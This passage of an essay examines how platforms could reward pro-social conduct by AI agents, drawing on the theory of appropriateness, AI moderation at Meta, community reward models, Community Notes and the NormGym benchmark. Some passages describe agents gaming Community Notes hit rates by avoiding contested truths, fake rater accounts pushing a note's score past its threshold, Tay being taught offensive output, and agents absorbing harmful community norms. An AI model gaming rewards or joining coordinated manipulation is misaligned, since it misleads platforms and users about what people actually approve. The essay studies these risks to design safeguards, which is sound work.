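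In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that rational people would eventually agree on one ethics. They accept that better information can resolve some disputes, but argue that others come from incompatible values and persist however long people discuss them. In the diabetes thread, medical evidence can settle whether the supplement replaces insulin, but people could still disagree about how rude a correction may be.

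### Appropriate to whom?

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) instead ask whether conduct is appropriate in its setting. They define a sanction as any words or action that convey approval or disapproval, so praise counts as well as punishment. A norm exists when people in a large group, including strangers, habitually encourage some behaviour or discourage its opposite. Some norms are explicit, such as a written rule against insults. Others are implicit and nobody can state them precisely, such as how close to stand to someone during a conversation.

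This fits the variation on Reddit well. Swearing may be fine from an agent that helps to write comedy but not from one that teaches young children, even if both run on the same model. Under the theory, an owner can make an agent speak however they like in private, but once it talks to other people or their agents, the group's norms determine what is appropriate.

The main argument for the theory is that societies already work this way. Members of opposing parties can pass laws together without sharing values, because they follow the same procedures. Leibo and colleagues think stability depends more on courts, negotiation and habits of compromise than on shared beliefs. They also argue that a single standard for all AI systems would force some groups' values on others and make the systems too bland to be very useful to anyone.

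The hardest cases for this theory are communities whose own norms are harmful. In *Incels on Reddit*, Gillett and Suzor (2021) describe Reddit's long history of hosting communities that encouraged white supremacy or violence against women, and the criticism that it failed to enforce its site-wide rules. Such communities can be strict about their own norms. r/Incels, a forum for an online subculture known for its hostility to women, was one of the 100 communities that Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied, so its moderators must have removed at least 5,000 comments in ten months. An agent that learned what was appropriate from a community like that could learn to take part in its harmful behaviour.

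Leibo and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their 2024 paper, noting that people once considered slavery appropriate and that women now do more than their share of unrewarding office tasks partly because others expect it of them. They also ask whether a company should step in when an extremist network instructs a chatbot built on the company's model to deny the Holocaust. They think no single answer fits every such case, but they would have the company keep some basic safeguards in place whatever a community adds.

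In their 2025 paper, Leibo and colleagues deny that the theory is relativism, the view that no community's morality is better than another's. They argue that people can study which institutions prevent destructive conflict, even if norms differ. Societies can also defend a few principles, such as condemning war crimes, as practical necessities rather than timeless truths.

That reply is only partly convincing. Principles that every community must respect are a universal core, however they are justified. Preventing conflict isn't enough either, because an unjust society can be stable, as some slave societies were for centuries. The theory explains well why the same comment succeeds on one forum and fails on another. But a platform needs another standard, such as harm or welfare, to judge that a whole community is wrong.

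### What moderation errors cost

Misreading a community's norms has larger consequences when software enforces the rules. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced in March 2026 that it would use fewer outside moderators and rely more on language models. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that language models have replaced about half of human moderation requests, and that Meta plans to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year.

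In November, Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the change had been "a mess". They said the AI systems often misread nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and took down posts that broke no rule (Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Users also found it harder to get mistakes corrected, because some of the remaining teams had only half to two-thirds of their former staff.

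Meta disputes this. It says that in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes on average than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. It also says that users can appeal, and it expects language models to handle nuance better than its older software and to cover more languages.

Both accounts could be true, because moderation can improve on average while getting worse in some languages. Suppose human reviewers make 900 mistakes on English posts and 100 on posts in other languages, while AI makes 720 and 150 on the same posts. With AI, the total falls by 13%, from 1,000 to 870, but mistakes in other languages rise by half. The reports don't break Meta's results down by language, and the employees, who spoke after cuts to their own teams, gave no error counts. Publishing the results for each language would do much to settle the dispute.

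Appeals can correct individual mistakes and also provide decisions that moderation models can learn from. Meta trained its models partly on human reviewers' decisions in earlier appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. With fewer reviewers, the models may have fewer new decisions to learn from as slang and norms change. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, recall that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called in 2020 for automated moderation to be transparent and easy to appeal.

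Similar errors happen within English. Leibo and colleagues cite research showing that both software and human moderators flag posts in African American English as offensive more often than other posts. Toxicity software also gives high scores to drag queens who insult each other affectionately. In these cases the moderator may recognise every word but miss what it means in that community.

If a platform used such software to penalise agents, the errors would be unfair and would also weaken its incentives. In the forum example, the platform catches one skipped check in four. Suppose it wrongly charges for a fifth of checked claims in another language, instead of a tenth. The minimum charge for those claims would rise from about 6.7 to 20. Honest agents would then lose an average of 4 per claim, twice what each earns when both check, so their owners would do better to leave.

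### Do norms made for people suit agents?

Many online norms assume that participants write at human speed. Suppose a thread has 1,000 readers and each needs two seconds to skip a thank-you. One thank-you takes about 33 minutes of their combined time, but 200 agents posting one each take about 111 hours. A community that tolerates occasional thanks from people may therefore need a stricter rule for agents, even if each agent behaves as a polite person would.

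The working definition of pro-social behaviour is also hard to apply to AI agents, because it requires some effort or sacrifice from whoever acts. When a person writes a kind message, the time it takes is part of what makes it meaningful. An agent can write thousands with almost no effort, so few would count as pro-social under the definition, even if they helped the people who received them. The definition still fits acts that take an agent more effort, such as checking a claim. For acts that take little, a platform could drop this requirement and consider only whether anyone benefits.

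Disapproval may also carry less weight among agents. Leibo and colleagues note that when someone takes the trouble to rebuke a stranger, others see it as a sign that the person belongs to the group and deserves trust. An agent can issue a rebuke with almost no effort, so the rebuke is much weaker evidence of either. Shame also often leads people to change their behaviour, and Herrmann and colleagues suggest that this may help to explain why punishment worked better in some cities than in others. There is little reason to expect shame to change how agents behave. In Teo's version of the same game, Qwen models didn't even cut back in a round they had been told was the last. Leibo and colleagues expect sanctions between machines to take other forms, such as limits on data, computing power or network access.

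Learning norms from agents' behaviour is also risky. Feng and colleagues found recurring types of post in most Moltbook communities and treated them as evidence of norms. But posts from the token scheme made up 57% of their data, so a program that learned from frequency alone would classify them as normal. Leibo and colleagues count a common behaviour as a norm only if others encourage it, and many of the agents that discussed the scheme complained about it.

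Learning from approval instead of frequency is also risky because participants can coordinate. In 2016, a group of users deliberately taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, to write offensive messages. Agents could do this on a much larger scale by approving of one another's posts. Leibo and colleagues recommend checking whether feedback comes from a trustworthy source, and testing a newly learned norm before an agent acts on it. They also warn that norms among machines could drift away from human values if people cannot sanction the machines. Moltbook, where only agents are supposed to post, is an early example of that arrangement.

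## Can a platform reward good conduct without imposing one standard?

A platform with many communities can reward good conduct without deciding what counts as pro-social in each one. It can ban a few things everywhere and leave the rest to local rules, or train a separate scoring system on each community's votes. It can reward conduct that people on opposite sides both approve of. It can also let agents learn local norms by watching what others punish.

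### A few bans for everyone, local rules for the rest

Reddit already has two levels of rules for its human users. According to *Tiered Anonymity on Social-Media Platforms as a Countermeasure against Deepfakes* (2025), about 400 paid staff enforce the site-wide rules, while roughly 60,000 volunteers write and enforce further rules for more than 100,000 communities. A community can add to the site-wide rules but can't waive them.

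If a platform turned such rules into rewards for agents, it would have to stop local approval from outweighing the penalty for breaking a site-wide rule. Suppose that penalty is 5 points, and a post its community likes earns 8 points in votes. An agent then gains 3 points by posting a slur that the community enjoys. The platform could cancel the local reward whenever it finds a violation, leaving only the penalty. As with other penalties, this one must be larger if the platform misses many violations. If it finds just one in three, the penalty has to exceed 16 points for the agent to lose points on average.

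The local part of the reward depends on volunteers. Reddit has fewer moderators than communities, so many small communities probably get little attention. A faction that takes over a community's moderation also controls its rewards, and members who disagree may have to leave. Leaving is easier on Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers. *Federating Governance* (2026) describes each server setting its own rules while its members still interact with people on other servers. Agents, including those a community had good reason to ban, could move between communities just as easily.

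An agent that reads a community's written rules also learns only part of what the community expects. *Decoding the Rule Book* notes that communities with similar rules, such as "Be civil", differ in what they remove. Using a language model to enforce the rules could make this problem worse. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that volunteers lose expertise when they stop applying the rules themselves, and that communities may rewrite their rules so that a model can apply them.

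Nobody appears to have tested the two levels together with agents. The simulated town had bans but no local communities. Moltbook banned crypto promotion in its main community, but too many other things changed at the same time to isolate the ban's effect.

### A reward model for each community

A reward model is a program that predicts how much people would like a piece of text. Developers use its scores to train a language model, and they usually use one reward model for everybody. *ComPO*, by Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024), adds the name of a community to the reward model's input. They collected about 1.4 million pairs of comments from 187 Reddit communities. Both comments in a pair replied to the same post, and the preferred one had at least twice as many votes as the other despite appearing later.

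Training minimises this quantity for each pair:

loss = −log σ(f(c, x, y₁) − f(c, x, y₂))

Here *c* is the community, *x* is the post, y₁ is the preferred comment, y₂ is the other comment, and *f* is the model's score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the difference between two scores into a probability. If the model scores the preferred comment 1 point higher, the community's choice gets a probability of 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores that comment 1 point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. After training on many pairs, the model's scores can reflect that r/AskHistorians expects detailed answers with sources while r/History tolerates casual ones.

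Adding the community's name improved the predictions only slightly. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 64.5% in communities about gender and sexuality, and from 66.1% to 66.2% in science communities. The community is often clear from the post itself, so the name may add little. The name mattered more when Kumar and colleagues trained a language model to write answers. Human judges preferred the answers the model wrote when given the community's name, and giving it a wrong name made the answers worse.

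#### Small communities and minorities

This design relies on a community's voters for its signal, and small communities have few voters. *CommunityBench* tested whether 17 models could predict which of about four answers a given community had preferred. The best model was right 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing, and accuracy was lower for communities with few subscribers.

A platform could fill the gap by mixing a local score with a general one:

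score = (n × local score + k × general score) / (n + k)

The number of local comparisons is *n*, and *k* is the number the platform wants before it relies mainly on local votes. If *k* is 1,000, a community with 100 comparisons determines only 9% of its own score. The mixture reduces errors from scarce data by applying the majority's standard to small communities, which separate models were meant to avoid. *The Language of Approval* (2025) suggests that communities whose discussions differ from the rest would lose most. Those communities benefited from local models, while a shared model served more typical communities well.

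Minorities within a community have a similar problem. Suppose 70% of members prefer a joke and 30% prefer a serious answer. The loss is smallest when the joke scores log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, more than the serious answer. An agent that always chooses the higher score will then joke every time, so 30% of members never get the answer they prefer. Training the agent to vary its replies would help, but the agent would need to know how opinion is divided, which *CommunityBench* found models struggled to predict.

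#### When every candidate answer is alike

Votes can only reveal preferences among the options on offer. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among answers to everyday questions. Some answers reflected religious or traditional values and others secular ones, and some emphasised security and others self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. However, English answers from 21 language models clustered around secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

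When a model generated four answers independently, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. Asking for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the share to 60%. Training on these varied sets from a single model taught preferences that training on answers from 21 models had largely missed. Zhang and colleagues then used the method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by people in the five countries.

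Those groups are national populations rather than online communities, but a forum where agents write most of the posts could have the same problem. If all the agents give similar answers, even an honest vote can't show that members wanted something else. The platform could ask agents for contrasting drafts, or reserve some visibility for unusual posts.

Letting agents vote adds the risk that a voting ring could influence the reward model as well as the ranking of its own posts. In the closest test with agents, El and Zou trained them on a simulated audience, and the harm depended partly on that audience's tastes. No study seems to have used community-specific reward models to set incentives for agents on a live platform.

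### Approval from people who usually disagree

X's Community Notes system looks for approval that crosses a divide. Contributors write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). *Birdwatch* (2022), named after the system's earlier version, introduced the formula for predicting a rating:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

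- μ is the general level of ratings
- i_u is how generous rater *u* tends to be
- i_n is the helpfulness of note *n*, which decides whether X publishes it
- f_u·f_n is the match between the rater's viewpoint and the note's

The software sets all these numbers at once so that the predictions fit the actual ratings as closely as possible. Raters don't declare a viewpoint, but those who tend to like the same notes end up with similar values of f_u.

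Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1. Let μ be 0.2 and assume everyone is equally generous, so i_u is 0.

| Note | Average from the 80 | Average from the 20 | Average of all ratings | Viewpoint, f_n | Helpfulness, i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked by one side | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Liked moderately by both | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.5 |

For the first note, the formula predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.9 for the larger side and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.1 for the smaller. A simple average would rank this note first because the larger side likes it. The formula attributes much of that support to viewpoint, so the note that both sides moderately like ranks first instead.

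*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that a note counts as helpful if its score, i_n, is at least 0.40 and as not helpful if it is −0.08 or below. Notes with scores in between need more ratings.

#### Slow decisions

The software also pulls i_n towards zero when a note has few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that, with the other terms fixed, the effect is like adding about nine neutral ratings:

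i_n = average × k / (k + 9)

The average is what remains of the ratings after subtracting the other three terms, and *k* is the number of ratings. In the example, with 100 ratings, the two scores fall to about 0.28 and 0.46, so only the second note qualifies. The second note wouldn't qualify with fewer than 36 ratings.

This protects against a few friends approving a bad note, but it makes the system slow. Laprevotte reports that X publishes about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the original post. Mild approval can even lower a note's score. The second note scores 0.40 with exactly 36 ratings, but one more "somewhat helpful" rating, which leaves 0.3 after subtracting μ, lowers the score to 0.398.

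Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when its ratings are at least as strong on eight measures as those of several notes X has already published. In a replay of past data, this rule would have published 75% of the notes that X published, a median of 0.9 hours sooner. The rule hasn't run on the live system.

#### AI writers and human raters

Community Notes is also the closest real example of a platform rewarding agents for approval from people with different viewpoints. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting both people and language models write notes while only people rate them. X opened the system to AI writers in September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run Community Notes at SpaceXAI, describe how it works in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026).

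An AI writer first submits 50 notes for automatic checks, including whether their links work and whether any are abusive. After that, the number of notes it may submit depends on its "hit rate":

hit rate = (helpful notes − not-helpful notes) / all notes

Suppose 30 of an agent's 200 notes are helpful, 10 are unhelpful and 160 are undecided. Its hit rate, which is helpful notes minus unhelpful ones as a share of the total, is 10%, so it can write 50 notes a day. If it had held back 100 of the undecided notes, its hit rate would have been 20% and it could write 500 a day. The rule therefore rewards restraint, whereas a fixed cap treats careful and careless agents alike. Undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings don't count, so an agent isn't penalised for writing about posts that few people see.

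In June 2026, SpaceXAI's own agent, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful, while using only 22% of the ratings. It saves volunteers' time by predicting which notes will succeed and deleting those that start badly. Helpful notes per day rose by 86% in the first year of AI writing.

An earlier trial of a different AI writer, reported in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), had weaker results. Raters found 13% of the AI's notes helpful and rejected 1.1%, compared with 18% and 4.1% for human notes. The comparison is hard to interpret because the AI submitted its notes later than people did and so collected fewer ratings.

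These are real agents whose access depends on human approval, so the evidence is more relevant than that from most simulations. But Miller and colleagues didn't compare the hit-rate rule with a fixed cap or a reward for simple popularity. The growth in helpful notes could come from having more writers rather than from this incentive. The study also relied on raters' judgements of helpfulness and didn't check the AI notes for accuracy.

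An agent can raise its hit rate by avoiding subjects on which the two sides never agree. A true statement that one side rejects earns the agent little credit, even if the statement is important. The formula may also measure the wrong divide. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that X limits viewpoint to a single axis to avoid fitting noise. In the diabetes forum, the important disagreement might be between patients and doctors, and a political axis wouldn't capture it.

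#### What if the raters were agents?

The formula treats a new rater as neutral until it has rated enough notes to reveal a viewpoint. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that this gives new accounts unusual influence because they appear impartial.

Suppose an owner sets up 34 new accounts to rate the one-sided note as fully helpful. Each contributes 0.8 after subtracting μ. With the other terms fixed, the note's score becomes:

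(100 × 0.3 + 34 × 0.8) / (134 + 9) = 0.40

The note now qualifies, although nobody on the smaller side has changed their mind. X requires an account to have some activity before it can contribute, but agents could probably meet that requirement.

Goyal, Arora and Goel suggest giving more weight to raters whose past ratings, after adjusting for viewpoint, match the notes' estimated quality. They tested this on 45 million ratings from before the 2024 US election. For widely rated notes, the weighted method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to be as accurate as the current one, and simulated attacks moved the scores much less. However, the quality estimate comes from the raters themselves, so if copies of one model supplied most of the ratings, they might agree with each other and earn extra weight.

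Agents may also disagree too little for the method to work. If they resemble the 21 models in the Community Alignment study, they would have no strong divide for a note to bridge, and the score would be close to a simple average. Community Notes provides no evidence on this because it leaves rating to people, and Moltbook's agents hardly voted.

### Field trials of pro-social feeds

A platform can use similar ideas to choose what people see. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people in the US to keep their usual Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or get one of five alternatives. A browser extension altered the feeds for six months around the 2024 election.

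One alternative, "Diverse Approval", replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. The approval was therefore predicted, not collected from people who actually disagreed.

Across all five alternatives, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The change is small, but it would reverse about two and a half years of the gap's recent growth in the US. Two alternatives had statistically significant effects of their own. One promoted constructive posts and demoted insults and outrage, and the other added news from a range of reliable sources. Diverse Approval did not have a significant effect.

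On average, people spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. Diverse Approval was the exception on X, where it reduced the time people spent. These results suggest that a healthier feed doesn't always hurt a platform's business, although participants also reported slightly worse experiences overall.

The trial measured how readers responded. It couldn't measure whether writers would produce different posts, which is the effect that matters most for rewarding agents, because few writers would have noticed any change in their audience. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a whole platform changed its ranking, since writers would then have a reason to change what they post.

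Simulations can include the writers of posts, but the agents usually play people. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) gave 500 GPT-4o-mini agents the backgrounds of American survey respondents and let them post, repost and follow each other. Promoting posts with signs of empathy and reasoning weakened the advantage of the most partisan users and slightly increased links between the parties, but it also concentrated attention on fewer posts. Showing posts in chronological order spread attention more evenly but increased the advantage of partisan users.

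*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) treats LLM simulations of people as a way to narrow down ideas before testing them on real people. Simulating people differs from testing agents that pursue their owners' goals. There appears to be no field trial of pro-social ranking on a platform where agents write the posts.

### Learning norms from what others punish

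The remaining option is to let agents discover each community's norms after they arrive. In their theory of appropriateness, Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers will adopt existing norms because other members sanction them when they don't.

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes an early design in which agents learn norms from their own group. Each agent could see every punishment in its group and used this information to train a classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into approved and disapproved. Each agent also had a built-in motivation to punish whatever the group disapproved of. Shared norms emerged, and under some conditions they helped the group. The same motivation could entrench a harmful norm, so a platform using this design would still need some bans of its own. The agents were small learning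 programs in simulated worlds rather than language models.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models by placing a newcomer among five to nine other agents in a simulated place, such as a café, that has a hidden rule. The 50 rules are deliberately arbitrary, such as which door to leave by or what shape of queue to form, so that a model can't rely on norms it learned in training. Agents can break the rule, but a red cross then appears over the offender for everyone to see. While the newcomer is learning, at least one of the other agents breaks the rule.

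The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule while pursuing its own task. The researchers then give it new tasks, and it succeeds only if it finishes without breaking the rule.

| Model | Success |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% |

The best human attempts succeeded 88% of the time on a random half of the rules. Small open models almost always failed. Once it had a rule, GPT-5.6 Sol usually followed it, so its main difficulty was finding the rule.

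The models learned mostly from their own violations, less from seeing others punished, and almost nothing from seeing others behave acceptably. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of another group. It saw other agents break this imagined rule 173 times without punishment, but gave up the belief only after its own move was penalised. Training a small model on some rules raised its success on unfamiliar ones from zero to at most 13.7%, and it still learned little from watching others.

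An agent that learns this way has to break a community's rules before it can follow them. If each of the 121,000 agents that posted on Moltbook had to break a norm once to learn it, that norm would be broken 121,000 times. An agent that forgets between sessions might repeat its mistake the next day.

Real communities are also harder to learn from than *NormGym*. Its rules never changed, its punishments were immediate and public, and it punished only rule-breakers. A moderator may remove a comment hours after it was posted without explanation, and a small community may punish too rarely for a newcomer to see a pattern. Coordinated accounts could also teach newcomers a false norm by punishing acceptable conduct, a possibility Li and colleagues didn't test.

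The result for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that when a community can put its rules into words, it can simply tell newcomers what they are. Unwritten norms are harder to teach. Publishing examples of removed posts may not help much, because these models learned little from other agents' mistakes. It might work better to warn an agent privately after its first minor violation, giving the reason but no penalty.
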